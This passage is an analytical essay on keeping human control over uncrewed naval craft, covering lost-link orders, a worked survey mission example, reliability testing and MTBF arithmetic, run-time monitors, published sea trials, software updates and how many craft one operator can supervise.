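The 2020 report recommended field experiments but did not include any, and Brutzman's project summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, also describes them as a later step. The report concludes that people can keep control of craft over long distances and periods, but its evidence supports only the claim that people can write orders in this form and catch some kinds of mistake before launch. The simulations can't show whether a craft at sea, with poor sonar data, would correctly judge that it had failed or met an exception.

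### Continue, wait, return or surface

A commander has four basic choices for lost-link behaviour:

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The craft finishes its work, and an enemy gains little by jamming the link | Its orders may be out of date |
| Wait | A brief fault may clear, and people know roughly where to look | It uses energy, may drift or obstruct traffic, and achieves nothing if the craft's own radio has failed |
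| Return | The navy recovers the craft and its data | The task goes undone, and the route may lead an enemy to the base |
| Surface | A submerged craft regains radio and satellite positioning | It reveals itself and risks collision or capture |

*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) has the craft halt and await further orders after an unexpected problem. This is sensible for an aircraft or boat working beside its own ship, but it works badly for other craft. A drone may be able to hover, while a boat that stops its engine drifts, and an underwater vehicle may sink, float up or have to keep moving to hold its depth. A submerged craft will also not receive new orders unless it puts up an antenna.

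An enemy who can jam the link can trigger whatever behaviour the commander chose for loss of contact. If the craft always returns, the enemy can end a patrol by jamming the link, and if it always surfaces, the enemy can reveal its position. This favours continuing the task in wartime, at least when outdated orders would do little harm, but it counts against continuing any task that might use force.

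The orders can also combine these choices in sequence. A surface craft that normally reports every ten minutes might continue for half an hour, wait for two hours, go back to where the link last worked, and then head home. The commander should set those times based on how often, and for how long, the link fails for harmless reasons. If it drops for twenty minutes every night, a craft that turns back after ten will cut short every overnight patrol.

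A submerged craft on a silent mission is expected to lose its link, so a missed appointment, such as finding no recovery ship at the agreed place, should trigger a change of behaviour rather than the lost link.

### A ten-day survey

Suppose a commander wants to know whether ships can safely anchor in an area 12 nautical miles from north to south and 6 miles wide. An underwater craft surveys it at 3 knots along 40 parallel lines, which takes 160 hours. The area is 60 miles from base, or 15 hours each way, so 50 of the 240 hours are spare. Another country's waters begin 6 miles east of the area. The order, with invented figures, names the commander and a successor and then continues:

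| Item | Order | How the craft tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Find hazards to anchoring; half a map on day ten is better than a whole map on day twelve | No test; the planner uses it to set the sequence and deadlines |
| Goals | Travel to the area, survey the western half, take a satellite fix, survey the eastern half, return | Distance covered, and share of the seabed with usable sonar data |
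| Area | Never cross the turn-back line, 3 miles east of the survey area | Estimated position plus the largest likely error |
| Time | Start the eastern half by hour 120, leave by hour 216, arrive by hour 240 | Clock |
| Permitted | Repeat poor lines, change their order, go round obstacles | Sonar quality and range |
| Forbidden | Transmit, touch objects, or go within 500 metres of a vessel, except where a later item requires it | Radio state and sonar range |
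| End the survey and return | Battery below 30%, or sonar failure | Onboard monitoring |
| Surface and report | On reaching the turn-back line, on flooding, or if no recovery ship appears by hour 246 | Position, water sensor, clock |
| Distress call within 5 miles | Relay it, go there, show a light and await orders | Radio, when the antenna is up |
| Lost-link behaviour | Continue, since silence is normal | None needed |
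| Priority | Human life, then foreign waters, secrecy, the craft, the survey | Applies when two items conflict |

In Brutzman's terms, finishing the western half is a success, running out of time there is a failure, and the reasons to surface and report are exceptions. After a failure, the craft still starts the eastern half.

At hour 170, the craft is on its second-last line, a quarter of a mile inside the eastern edge, when a 2-knot current starts to push it east. It can stay on the line by steering partly into the current, but this slows its progress from 3 knots to about 2.2. The line takes nearly five and a half hours instead of four, but the spare time easily covers the delay.

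Then weed fouls the propeller and cuts the craft's top speed to 2 knots, just as the current rises to 3. Even heading west at full power, the craft drifts a mile east every hour. It appears to be 3.25 miles from the turn-back line, but it took its last satellite fix 75 hours ago. If the error can grow by 0.4 miles a day, the true distance could be as little as 2 miles. After two hours, the craft has to assume it is at the line, so it surfaces, takes a fix and reports.

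The craft could then be 3 hours from foreign waters and still drifting. A recovery ship 60 miles away, travelling at 15 knots, would need 4 hours to reach it, so the craft could cross the border even if it followed the order exactly. The commander could move the line west, but it would be better to order the craft to surface once it has drifted towards the border for 30 minutes despite running at full power. That would leave at least four and a half hours, enough time for the ship to arrive. The planners could have found the problem before launch by testing the order against a damaged propeller and a strong current together.

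**The vessel in distress.** At hour 95, the craft comes up between the two halves of the survey to take its fix, and its radio picks up a distress call from a fishing boat 3 miles away. Human life has the highest priority, so the craft relays the call by satellite and travels on the surface to the boat at 5 knots, arriving after 36 minutes. It shows a light and waits. It is no longer hidden, but the commander can now communicate with it and decide what it does next.

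An hour earlier, the craft would have passed beneath the same boat without hearing the call, because radio doesn't reach it under water. For nearly the whole mission, it would be unable to tell when an order to "help any vessel in distress" applied, even though such an order would read better. An enemy might also send a false call to lure the craft to the surface. A commander worried about that could have it relay the call without approaching, or in wartime could put secrecy first and take responsibility for the result.

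In both cases the craft carries out a choice that the commander made in advance. This fits what Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls a "will-extending" system, which he thinks remains under meaningful human control with no human in the loop.

### How an order fails

**The order omits a case.** On day two the sonar finds what looks like a mine. Ships are already crossing the area, but the craft keeps surveying and nobody hears about it until day ten. The survey is succeeding and the craft has broken no limit, so no exception occurs. Checking every path through the mission wouldn't reveal the gap, because none of them includes this case. The team could instead ask what the craft might find that the commander would want to know about the same day. They could then add an instruction to surface and report a suspected mine, but each false alarm would reveal the craft.

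**Two constraints conflict.** Suppose an earlier draft forbade the craft to surface before hour 216 or to cross the turn-back line. Each constraint is reasonable, but with a fouled propeller in a strong current the craft can't obey both. A logic check should find instructions that always contradict each other, such as a goal inside a forbidden area, but these two conflict only in certain conditions, so the order is logically consistent. After designing the lifeboat mission, Brutzman concluded that several constraints can coexist but that combining them "requires careful thought".

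A list of priorities lets the craft act when its orders conflict in a way that nobody foresaw. But such a list is crude. Under the sample order, even a faint and probably false distress call outranks the secrecy of the whole mission.

**The situation changes after launch.** On day three the neighbouring country announces a submarine exercise just east of the survey area, and the commander no longer wants the craft near the border. Devitt cites Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A craft out of contact will continue with a bad plan that people could abandon.

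The commander can limit the damage by making permission expire. When the craft comes up for its fix at hour 95, it could also listen for a short signed message, and survey the eastern half only if the message confirms it. But a faulty antenna would then leave that half of the map blank. Nothing can reach the craft after hour 95 anyway, so the commander has to decide whether surveying the eastern half is worth being unable to change the orders for about five days.

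A commander can easily sign an order without understanding it, because an order that a computer can check may be far too long for a person to follow. A mission with twenty goals in a row, each of which can succeed or fail and then continue, has over a million paths, which a computer can work through quickly but an officer can't read. Brutzman and colleagues sensibly propose that an officer should be able to say that he understands the mission and that his own team could carry it out. If he can't, the order probably needs rewriting.

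Under Devitt's proposal, the officer who signs must know the craft intimately, while more senior commanders need only a summary of the main decisions and limits. The summary is a weak point, because whoever writes it decides which cases a senior commander sees. To test a commander's understanding, somebody else could choose five awkward situations, have the commander predict what the craft will do in each, and run them in simulation. If a prediction is wrong, the craft should not sail, because either the commander has misunderstood the order or the order doesn't express what he wanted.

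### Drafting orders with a language model

Turning intent into a structured file is slow, but a language model can draft one from a few plain sentences. Engineers have begun to put such models between operators and marine robots. Because this work is at an early stage and published error rates for naval orders are hard to find, it is unclear how far a commander could rely on a draft.

Small error rates add up in a long order. If a model translated each instruction correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, about one in four orders with 30 instructions would contain a mistake. Format and logic checks would catch some of these mistakes, but not a turn-back line placed 3 miles west of the survey area instead of 3 miles east, if the rest of the order was consistent with it.

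Devitt suggests that commanders might one day task craft much as people prompt image generators, by specifying the type of task, the objects of interest, the objectives and the constraints. In her example, a magazine designer gave DALL-E hundreds of phrases before getting a suitable picture. The designer could see at once when a picture was wrong, but a commander can find a mistake in an order only by reading it closely or running it in simulation, and may miss it even then.

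In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues thought that statistical methods could help to classify contacts but were unsuitable for following rules of engagement. That objection applies less to a model that only drafts orders, provided that a person reads each order before a fixed program executes it. That person should be the officer giving the order, because a colleague can confirm that the order makes sense but not that it is what the officer meant.

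## Testing whether the machine deserves trust

A commander can write a sound order and still lose the craft if its sonar fails in rough water, so before signing the order, the commander needs evidence about the machine as well as the plan. The Royal Australian Navy wants machines that are robust, reliable and repeatable, and no single trial measures all three.

The navy also overstates what testing can show when it says that testing provides "proof" that risk stays within acceptable boundaries. Good trials might support the claim that a craft probably fails less than once in 1,000 hours in waters like those where it was tested. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how probable that is and which waters are similar enough.

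### A test for each property

Engineers test robustness by worsening conditions until the craft stops performing. They vary the sea state (a scale of wave height from 0 to 9), degrade or disconnect sensors, and jam radio and satellite signals. Four sea states, five sensor conditions and three levels of interference make 60 combinations. Changing one thing at a time would miss harmful pairs, like the fouled propeller and strong current that together pushed the survey craft towards a border. Twenty well-chosen runs can include every pair at least once, but not every set of three. The results should describe the conditions in which the craft can work, not just whether it passed. Engineers can't control the weather, so a short trial covers only the weather that occurs during it.

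Testers measure reliability as failures per mission hour, and they have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Under the navy's definition of reliability, a crossed limit or a turn that no engineer can explain from the log should count, as well as a dead engine. Any takeover by a person should also count, unless there is evidence that the craft would have coped. If takeovers were left out, an alert safety crew would make the craft look more reliable than it is. Engineers can sometimes find out whether the craft would have coped by replaying the recorded situation in simulation without the takeover.

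Repeatability describes how much outcomes vary when a craft runs the same mission many times. If two craft each survey the same square mile 20 times, one might always cover between 93% and 95% of the seabed, while the other averages 97% but once covers only 60%. A commander who will get a single run before a convoy arrives may well prefer the first craft, despite its lower average.

Identical runs are possible only in simulation, because tide and wind change between runs at sea. If 59 independent runs in a row stay within limits, a tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs would. To be equally confident that at least 99% would, the tester needs 299 independent runs in a row within limits.

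A craft can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If its software places it 300 metres east of its true position, it will miss the same strip of seabed on every run, even though the runs are nearly identical and nothing breaks down. Ten craft with the same software would all miss that strip. A craft may take a different route through an anchorage each time and never have an accident. Another may run all summer without a fault, then fail in its first steep sea.

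### How many hours are enough

Engineers usually express reliability as the mean time between failures, or MTBF. If failures happen at a constant rate and independently of one another, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is:

P(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−*t*/MTBF)

A craft with an MTBF of 1,000 hours has about a 49% chance of finishing a 30-day mission without a failure, because the mission lasts 720 hours and the formula gives e^(−0.72). The MTBF is an average, not a lifetime that every craft will reach, and about 63% of such craft would fail before 1,000 hours. If a navy sent out ten of them for 30 days, it could expect about five to finish without a failure. The chance that all ten would do so is 0.49^10, which is under 0.1%.

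For a 90% chance of finishing the month, a craft needs a mean time between failures of about 6,800 hours. For a 90% chance that all ten finish, each needs about 68,000 hours, or nearly eight years. Planning to lose some of the ten would be more sensible.

A navy can't observe the MTBF directly and has to infer it from trials. If the true figure were 1,000 hours or less, a craft would have at most a 5% chance of running 3,000 hours without failing, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So 3,000 failure-free hours support the claim that the MTBF is above 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. Each failure during the trial raises the hours needed:

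| Failures during the trial | Hours needed to show an MTBF above 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |

One craft needs 125 days at sea to accumulate 3,000 hours. Even a craft with a true mean time between failures of 3,000 hours, three times the requirement, has only a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. A navy that planned for exactly 3,000 hours would therefore reject many craft that met its requirement, or would feel pressure to reclassify a failure as something else.

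### Why the sea breaks the assumptions

Ten craft running for 300 hours each would provide as much evidence as one craft running for 3,000 only if the failure rate were constant, and at sea it changes over time. Weed and barnacles accumulate, seals wear and salt water gets into connectors. A fault that takes four weeks to develop will not appear in twelve-day trials, however many craft take part. New equipment also tends to fail early because of bad parts and poor assembly, so the failure rate may fall before it rises.

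Software fails when it meets a situation it handles badly, not because it wears out, so its failure rate depends on where the navy sends it. A craft's record in the open ocean off Western Australia is weak evidence of how it will perform in a strait full of unlit fishing boats.

The assumption of independence matters even more for a fleet. Ten craft with the same software may meet the same storm or jamming signal at the same time. In the example above, the chance that none of the ten finishes the month is about 0.1% if failures are independent, but 51% if a shared cause makes the craft all fail or all finish. The expected number of finishers is about five in both cases, so a navy that looked only at the average would miss the difference. Real fleets will be somewhere in between, and estimating where requires data on which failures the craft have in common.

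If ten craft running the same software spend 300 hours of trials in the same waters, they may all meet the same situations, and would then reveal little more about the software's faults than one craft would.

### Too many situations to test

A craft that is out of contact has to behave predictably whatever it meets, but checking its response to every possible input "will exceed the capability of conventional testing", according to a 2016 American defence study quoted by the Royal Australian Navy.

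Testers can only sample the situations an autonomous craft might meet, as a rough calculation shows. If 20 features of a situation matter, such as visibility, traffic and battery charge, and each can take ten values, there are 10^20 combinations. A computer that tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

Simulation gives a much larger sample than sea trials. At 100 times normal speed, one computer gets through 3,000 hours of patrol in 30 hours, so it can test how software responds to thousands of variations on an encounter. Simulated hours can't replace the 3,000 hours at sea, because a simulated pump fails only if somebody has written in a failure. Simulation is therefore poor at finding physical faults such as loose connectors.

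The Royal Australian Navy has a Systems Analysis and Integration Laboratory to check, before any hardware goes to sea, whether a craft's control system can work with its other systems. The navy says the laboratory is also developing an engineering reliability tool. Mark Pleiter, who managed a trial of an autonomous patrol boat for the shipbuilder Austal, told Janes that people learn much more from a real vessel than from a simulation. Austal had proposed the trial to the government, so he had an interest in saying this, but he is probably right about faults that nobody thought to model.

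Simulation and sea trials work best together if the engineers write down what the simulation predicts before the craft sails. If the simulation predicts that the craft will detect small wooden boats at 2 miles, but at sea it detects them at 1.2 miles, the engineers have to correct the model and repeat every simulated encounter that depended on the longer range.

Learned software adds a further problem, because the navy notes that a system trained to sort friendly aircraft from enemy ones will eventually choose its own distinguishing features. If most of the enemy pictures had cloudy skies, the system might learn to recognise cloud instead of the aircraft. It would still score well on test pictures from the same collection. Testers can catch this by changing the background and seeing whether the answer changes, but they can check only the features they suspect.

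### Proving a limit

The navy hopes that AI-enabled testing will provide mathematical proofs and certificates of bounded behaviour. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried.

The rule that turns a patrol craft back half a mile from the edge of its area is a good candidate. These figures are illustrative:

1. The craft moves at no more than 4 metres a second and checks its position every 5 seconds, so it can go 20 metres before the rule takes effect.
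2. The turn takes 60 seconds and carries it up to 150 metres further.
3. A current of up to 1 metre a second pushes it 65 metres in that time.
4. Its estimated position may be wrong by 30 metres.

The total is 265 metres, less than half a nautical mile (926 metres), so the craft can't cross the edge as long as all four statements hold and the rudder works. Checking this doesn't require knowing how the rest of the software chooses the craft's course.

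If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the fourth statement soon becomes false. An error growing by 0.4 miles a day, as in the ten-day survey, would use up the spare 661 metres in about 21 hours. After that, the proof would still be mathematically valid but would no longer apply to the craft. A certificate should therefore list its assumptions, and the craft should check as many of them as it can while running.

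Proofs about recognition are also much harder to write than proofs about movement. An engineer can define "half a mile from the edge" exactly, but not what a fishing boat looks like to a camera at dusk. For the foreseeable future, a navy will probably be able to prove things about how a craft moves, but will have to rely on statistics to judge how well it recognizes what is around it.

### Monitors and simpler controllers

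If testing can't cover everything that complex software might do, engineers can still limit the harm from failures. A run-time monitor is a small program that checks the craft's condition during the mission. When the craft approaches an unsafe condition, the monitor switches control from the complex software to a simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The simpler controller might only slow the craft, turn it away or hold its heading.

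The monitor has to act early enough for the simpler controller to succeed. If a craft needs 120 metres to stop, a monitor that reacts at 100 metres reacts too late, so the engineers set its trigger point according to what the simpler controller can do. They also need a rule for handing control back, or the craft may switch rapidly between the two controllers. This arrangement is one way to build the "deterministic controls" that the navy's glossary allows for.

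A monitor can greatly reduce the risk from complex software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets through about once in 100,000 hours. But if a fogged camera causes half of the mistakes and the monitor relies on the same camera, it will miss those too, and a mistake will get through about once in 2,000 hours. Giving the monitor a separate sensor may therefore improve safety more than a better program would.

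False alarms matter too. A monitor that gives one false alarm every 100 hours will give about seven in a 30-day mission. That is tolerable if the craft slows down for ten minutes each time and then continues, but if every alarm sends it home, it will almost never finish a mission. The simpler controller can also make things worse, for example by stopping the craft in a ferry lane.

The navy's plans for "minimum AI", or Min-AI, fit this approach. The navy defines Min-AI as just enough AI to make current systems "more discerning, effective and safe". Each Min-AI agent is a bounded program produced by machine learning for one purpose. An agent that only sorts sonar contacts has fewer inputs and fewer ways of doing harm than one that runs a patrol, so testers can check a larger share of the situations it might face.

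However, the navy lists many jobs for these agents, including mission planning, keeping craft out of one another's way, combining data and "AI safety". A dozen small agents that pass results to one another may be as hard to test as one large one. The main advantage of a simple safety monitor is that people can check it fully. An agent that monitors safety lacks this advantage because it is also a learned program, but it could still be useful as an additional alarm.

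### What the sea trials reported

Australia's Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial used *Sentinel*, a decommissioned 57-metre patrol boat with navigation software from Greenroom Robotics. From 16 to 19 April 2024, the boat covered 705 nautical miles off Western Australia and made nearly 150 manoeuvres to avoid other vessels and hazards. These figures come from Unmanned Systems Technology's *Greenroom Robotics*, a feature Greenroom wrote about its own software. ASDNews' *Austal Australia Completes Sea Trials for RAN's Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial* (2024) gives the shipbuilder's account, and RINA's *Autonomy trials green-light Greenroom-Austal collaboration* mentions a skeleton crew on standby, but none of the three is an independent evaluation.

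Greenroom says that 95% of the voyage was autonomous and that the crew did not need to intervene. Ocean News' *Autonomy in Action*, a promotional article, says the software was in control for "practically the entire voyage". Greenroom does not explain who or what controlled the other 5%, which could be nearly five hours over four days. The percentage alone doesn't show whether that time was one planned passage near a harbour or 288 takeovers of a minute each, and only the takeovers would be alarming.

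If nothing failed in those four days, the arithmetic above rules out only an MTBF below 32 hours. If all 150 manoeuvres succeeded, the failure rate could still be one in 50. The trial is good evidence that the software can navigate a real ship along a coast, but very little evidence about how a ship would run for a month without a crew, because it covered only four days and the people aboard could have dealt with a machinery fault. Janes reports plans for a further trial on a newer Evolved Cape-class patrol boat.

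The older American programme, Ghost Fleet Overlord, produced longer voyages. The US Department of Defense announced that *Ranger* had sailed more than 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California in 2020, 97% autonomously, and that *Nomad* had made a similar passage of 4,421 miles in 2021, 98% autonomously. *Ranger* also test-fired an SM-6 missile in 2021, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*. The firing was evidence that the ship could launch the weapon, but not of how often its navigation failed. *Ranger* later took part in a refuelling test for a different programme. DARPA's *Automated Fueling-At-Sea Test Completed for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Program* (2024) describes the people aboard as observers only.

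*Defiant* is a 55-metre ship that DARPA, the US military's research agency, designed with no provision for people. Greg Avicola, who manages the programme, considers reliability the hardest remaining problem once nobody is aboard to maintain the ship, so *Defiant* is a better test of it than *Sentinel*. In September 2025 *Defiant* sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to California in five days, and another 1,000 miles by the end of the month, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. It also docked several times using its autonomy system and received water in a refuelling demonstration with nobody aboard.

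DARPA's public log has no count of failures or remote interventions. Engineers spent the following winter making changes "to improve reliability and robustness", so the voyages or later inspections presumably revealed something to improve, but the agency did not say what. According to Naval Technology, *Defiant* was designed to operate in conditions up to sea state 5 and survive up to sea state 7. Neither source reports the sea states it actually met.

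| Trial | Distance (nautical miles) | Time | Human part | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ranger*, 2020 | Over 4,700 | No figure | 97% autonomous | No count |
| *Nomad*, 2021 | 4,421 | No figure | 98% autonomous | No count |
| *Sentinel*, April 2024 | 705 | 4 days | 95% autonomous, crew on standby | No count |
| *Defiant*, September 2025, first passage | Over 1,100 | 5 days | No count of interventions | No count |
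| *Defiant*, September 2025, later passages | 1,000 | No figure | No count of interventions | No count |
| *Sea Hunter*, 2026 | Over 2,000 | No figure | Autonomous, according to its maker | No count |

*Sea Hunter* sailed from Hawaii to San Diego in 2026. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* attributes the distance figure to the ship's maker, Leidos. The company also claims that the sister ship *Seahawk* reached its waypoints without GPS during testing. This is the right kind of robustness test, but the result is hard to judge without a distance or an error figure.

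Leidos reports a more impressive total of 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" over more than a decade. With no failures in that time, the hours would support an MTBF above 4,600 hours; with ten, about 825. The total can't support either number, because "safe" doesn't mean free of failures and the hours combine different vessels and many versions of the software.

In December 2025, the shipbuilder HII delivered and tested two small craft, and the US government led autonomy assessments as part of the tests. The nearest thing to an outside judgement is a memorandum from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the project. HII quotes it in MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*, where the unit concludes that the craft met its key goals and measures of success. A buyer has more reason than a maker to notice faults, but HII chose the quotations, and its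 announcement gives no distances, failure counts or values for those measures.

The US Navy's largest recent competition provides less evidence of reliability than its scale suggests. *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026) reported in June that the navy had chosen seven companies for trials at sea. *Prototype Warfare* (Richards) reports that the navy had asked for ships that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in waves of about 8 feet. At that speed the voyage takes 100 hours, and a ship that completed it without a failure would have shown a mean time between failures (MTBF) above 33 hours. Meeting the requirement would be demanding for the hull and engines, but it would be weak evidence that the ship can stay out for a month.

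On 29 September 2026 the navy announced plans to order 30 craft, ten from each of three companies (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). Richards mentions a court ruling of October 2026, and so was writing after the announcement, but still describes the demonstrations as unfinished. If both accounts are right, the navy announced the order before it had all the results. That could be a reasonable risk, because the 30 craft will produce evidence of their own. Richards makes a similar argument, that sailors who use prototypes may discover that the requirement was wrong. But such experiments are a poor substitute for counting failures. The Royal Australian Navy makes this distinction, specifying that its Autonomous Warrior demonstrations are not test and evaluation.

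A more useful trial report would give the software version, the hours in each sea state, the number of close encounters, and every failure and human takeover with its cause. Navies may have this information but classify it because it would help an enemy. If so, outsiders can't treat the published distances as evidence of reliability. A commander should ask for the classified figures before relying on a craft, and so should the sailors who supervise it, since their trust ought to depend on its record.

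### When the software keeps changing

Even a complete report would describe the craft only as it was during the trial. The Royal Australian Navy wants to upgrade hardware and software continually, a policy it calls "evergreening", because it expects any technological advantage to be temporary. It also wants to be able to modify systems rapidly at sea. Greenroom's customers receive updates for the life of the software, according to Ocean News.

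Each update weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. With monthly updates, one craft can test each version for at most about 720 hours. A navy would need more than four craft constantly at sea to gather 3,000 hours before the next update, and by then it would be about to replace the software it had tested. With weekly updates, it would need 18 craft. The strategy also cites a US Navy ambition to get new software into combat within 24 hours. A full day at sea without a failure would show only that the MTBF was above 8 hours.

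Hardware changes have the same effect. *Defiant* was testing new navigation and machinery software in March 2026, according to DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026). In May, Hyliion won a contract to test a new type of generator aboard, and in November, Arc announced that it would supply the electrical system, as MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) reports. The 2025 voyages remain good evidence about the hull but will be weak evidence of the new power supply's reliability.

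MarineLink also says the ship can stay at sea for up to 90 days, whereas DARPA's figure was a year. It isn't clear whether the goal has changed. To show with 95% confidence that a ship has even a 50% chance of completing its longest mission, a navy needs the equivalent of 4.3 such missions without a failure. That means about 13 months at sea for a 90-day ship and more than four years for a one-year ship, with no significant changes during that time.

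Updating the software is usually better than freezing it, provided that the navy works out which earlier evidence still applies after each update. Freezing it would avoid this work but leave known faults and security holes in place. The old evidence would also become less relevant as enemies learned to jam the craft and the traffic around it changed.

If engineers update everything except the monitor and the simpler controller, most of the evidence about those two parts still applies. The proof about the edge of the patrol area also holds as long as its assumptions do. An update that let the craft go faster would invalidate the proof even if the rule stayed the same, so someone has to check the assumptions after every update.

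Engineers can also rerun every earlier test automatically on the new version. The navy expects a permanent "test harness" to do this after each small change. It will catch old faults that return, but it can't reveal a new fault in a situation that nobody has recorded, so it makes sense to install an update on one or two craft first and keep the previous version ready. A fleet running two versions is also less likely to fail all at once, though it is more work to maintain.

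The navy itself raises the hardest case, in which an enemy finds a way to deceive the craft and deployed operators have to adjust its algorithms during the fight. The navy calls for rapid validation to re-establish trust. In a few hours, a team can rerun simulations and check that the limits still hold, but it can't measure a failure rate. The adjustment would remove the weakness the enemy exploited, but the commander wouldn't know how likely it was to have introduced others.

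The commander may reasonably decide to use a changed version of the craft, but on narrower tasks or under closer supervision than before. Any change to how it uses weapons may also require a new legal review. An officer who correctly predicted what a craft would do in five awkward situations did so for one version, so the orders should name that version, and the officer should repeat the exercise if it changes.

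## Supervising many craft from one control station

A craft with a good test record still needs someone to notice when it meets a situation its testers didn't foresee. The Royal Australian Navy once needed four people to run each craft, and it wants one person to run four, then a swarm. That requires a console that works with many kinds of craft and a person who can keep track of them all. Most published naval work is about the console, but the number of craft one person can supervise is probably limited more by that person's ability to keep track of them.

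### One set of rules for every craft

The engineering case for the common control environment is that it reduces the number of separate connections a navy needs between craft and control stations. If every manufacturer used its own messages, a navy with eight types of craft and five types of control station would need up to 40 connections. With a shared standard, it would need only 13, one for each type of craft and station.

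The Royal Australian Navy defines the environment as a framework of protocols, policies and standards that every craft must follow, whoever built it. The technical part covers the networks and message formats that carry data between a craft, its control station and a warship's combat system. The rest covers legal and regulatory standards, which the navy hopes will let new craft enter service quickly. The navy planned to buy control systems that comply with the framework.

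One stated aim is for a single human to "command many (and many types of)" craft at once. By the navy's own definitions, "command" should probably be "control". An admiral can already command fifty ships because each has a captain. Fifty uncrewed craft have no captains, so a person or a machine has to do the captains' work.

The navy planned design for 2022, building for 2023, trials for 2024 and the first deliveries for 2025. It divided the work into governance, collaboration, autonomy, commonality and integration. Under commonality, for example, it planned to demonstrate craft of different classes together in 2024 and start using groups of them "at scale" in 2025.

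Trials took place on roughly that timetable, but it is unclear whether the navy finished the rulebook. It had chosen SEA 1905, the mine countermeasures programme, as the example for putting the Campaign Plan into practice, but later cancelled the programme. In February 2026 the British, Australian and American navies were still working towards a common system for managing uncrewed craft, one of the year's aims in the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026). Australia may have completed its national standards without announcing it.

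The US Navy's nearest equivalent is the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, or UMAA. It divides a craft's software into services, such as manoeuvring, engineering, sensing and mission management, and specifies the messages between them. One company's mission-planning software can then send course changes in the same format whichever company wrote the steering software. The government owns the interfaces, so it can replace one supplier's planning software without paying for a new craft.

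A shared format makes it easier to send a message but doesn't ensure that the message is sensible. For example, "start engine" is a valid command but is dangerous if the boat is under tow.

### Sharing control between allies

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have tested common control in Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises under their AUKUS security partnership. According to EX2's *Defence tests autonomous capabilities during Ex AUKUS Maritime Big Play*, the series has largely replaced Australia's Exercise Autonomous Warrior. One purpose is to add a partner's equipment quickly. An official quoted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *'Maritime Big Play' in Pacific Demonstrates AUKUS Partner Compatibility* considered waiting weeks or months for each new system impractical.

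In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled craft near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled craft off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. The department's *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (2025) reports that in a July 2025 trial, an Australian team at Jervis Bay transferred mission control of a British extra-large underwater craft back to the UK, where the craft was located. The craft was the 12-metre *Excalibur*, and the Royal Navy (2025) also tested communicating with it while submerged.

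These demonstrations are good evidence that operators can control craft from across an ocean and transfer that control to others. A commander deciding whether to lend a craft would also want to know how long a handover takes, how often handovers fail, and what the craft does during the handover.

The exercises have grown since then. In late 2025 more than 200 people tested about 30 technologies on Australia's east coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). An exercise off Southern California from 5 to 25 October 2026 involved more than 40 autonomous and crewed systems and included live firing. It drew on three years of joint work on common command and control. But The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* notes that the US Navy did not disclose how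 many vessels took part. Without the numbers of craft and operators, outsiders can't tell whether common control reduces the number of people needed.

### How many craft one person can handle

Suppose a craft can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. While it works alone, the operator has time to attend to ten others, so the ceiling is 11 craft:

craft per operator ≤ (time alone ÷ time per interaction) + 1 = 300/30 + 1 = 11

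Robotics researchers call this number "fan-out". An operator at the ceiling is busy every second of the shift and switches instantly between craft. If she needs 20 seconds to remember what each craft was doing, every interaction takes 50 seconds and the ceiling drops to 7 craft. If she also needs 30% of her shift free to deal with surprises, it drops to 4. This matches the Royal Australian Navy's short-term goal only by coincidence, because the inputs are invented. A real navy would have to measure its own.

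The time craft spend waiting for their operator further reduces the number one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added this waiting time to a simulation of uncrewed aircraft, and the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them.

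How long an operator can leave a craft alone depends on its surroundings as well as its software, so it is easy to overestimate. On 10 August 2024 a 45-foot motorboat hit a small research craft on Lake Erie that belonged to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The craft was holding its position, and returned by itself whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, but it could not assess or avoid traffic (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The motorboat's driver had little chance of seeing the craft, because only about a foot of its hull was above the surface in three-foot waves.

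The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that a pilot was monitoring the craft from home with its cameras switched off. The motorboat was travelling at about 20 knots, so if a camera could have picked it out at half a mile, the pilot would have had 90 seconds to act. The craft could hold its position alone for hours, but somebody had to check for traffic about once a minute. A planner should use the one-minute figure in the formula.

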